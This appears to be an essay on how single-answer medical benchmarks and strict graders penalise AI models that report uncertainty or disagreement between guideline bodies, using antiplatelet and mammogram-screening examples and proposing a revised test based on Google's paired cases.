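Developers use benchmarks to compare and improve their models, and many medical benchmarks accept only one answer per question. One question in Wang and Chen's benchmark is whether antiplatelet drugs reduce deaths from all causes in people with intermittent claudication, which is leg pain from narrowed arteries. The accepted answer is "yes", because the underlying review found a risk ratio of 0.76, with a range from 0.60 to 0.98. A model may answer only "yes", "no" or that there isn't enough evidence, so the reply "probably, but the benefit could be as small as 2%" would be marked wrong, although it is a fair summary of the result.

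The same format would be worse for a question on which review bodies disagree, such as whether doctors should routinely recommend mammograms to women in their forties at average risk.

| Answer | Score if the key comes from the US task force | Score if the key comes from the Canadian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 |
| The US task force recommends it, but the Canadian draft does not | 0 | 0 |

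The third answer is the most informative and the only one that scores zero under both keys. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, including 50 like this one, and all the keys come from American bodies. Two models each get 90% of the other 950 questions right. The one that always follows American advice scores 90.5%, and the one that reports the disagreements scores 85.5%. A developer choosing between them by score would choose the model that doesn't report the disagreements. The 5-point gap is a little under half the 11.5-point gap between the weakest and strongest Gemini models in the main part of the Google study when they worked without documents.

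Graders who read full answers can be more flexible. Bergamaschi and colleagues give full marks to a plan that matches the guidance or offers a clinically appropriate alternative, so an answer that named both bodies might pass. But even when given the relevant extract, models lost some marks for "deferring or hedging immediate guideline actions". That penalty is right when a patient has an unstable heartbeat and needs treatment now. But a woman deciding about screening has time to hear that experts disagree, and a grader that treats both cases alike will discourage models from telling her.

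Researchers could adapt the Google cases to test for this with fairly little work, because each of the 731 pairs already has two answer keys. They could remove the patient's region from the question and give full marks only to answers that include both recommendations and where each one applies. They could then ask about mammograms, vaping and puberty blockers from several countries and in different words, and count how often each model gives one body's recommendation, blends several or reports that the bodies disagree.
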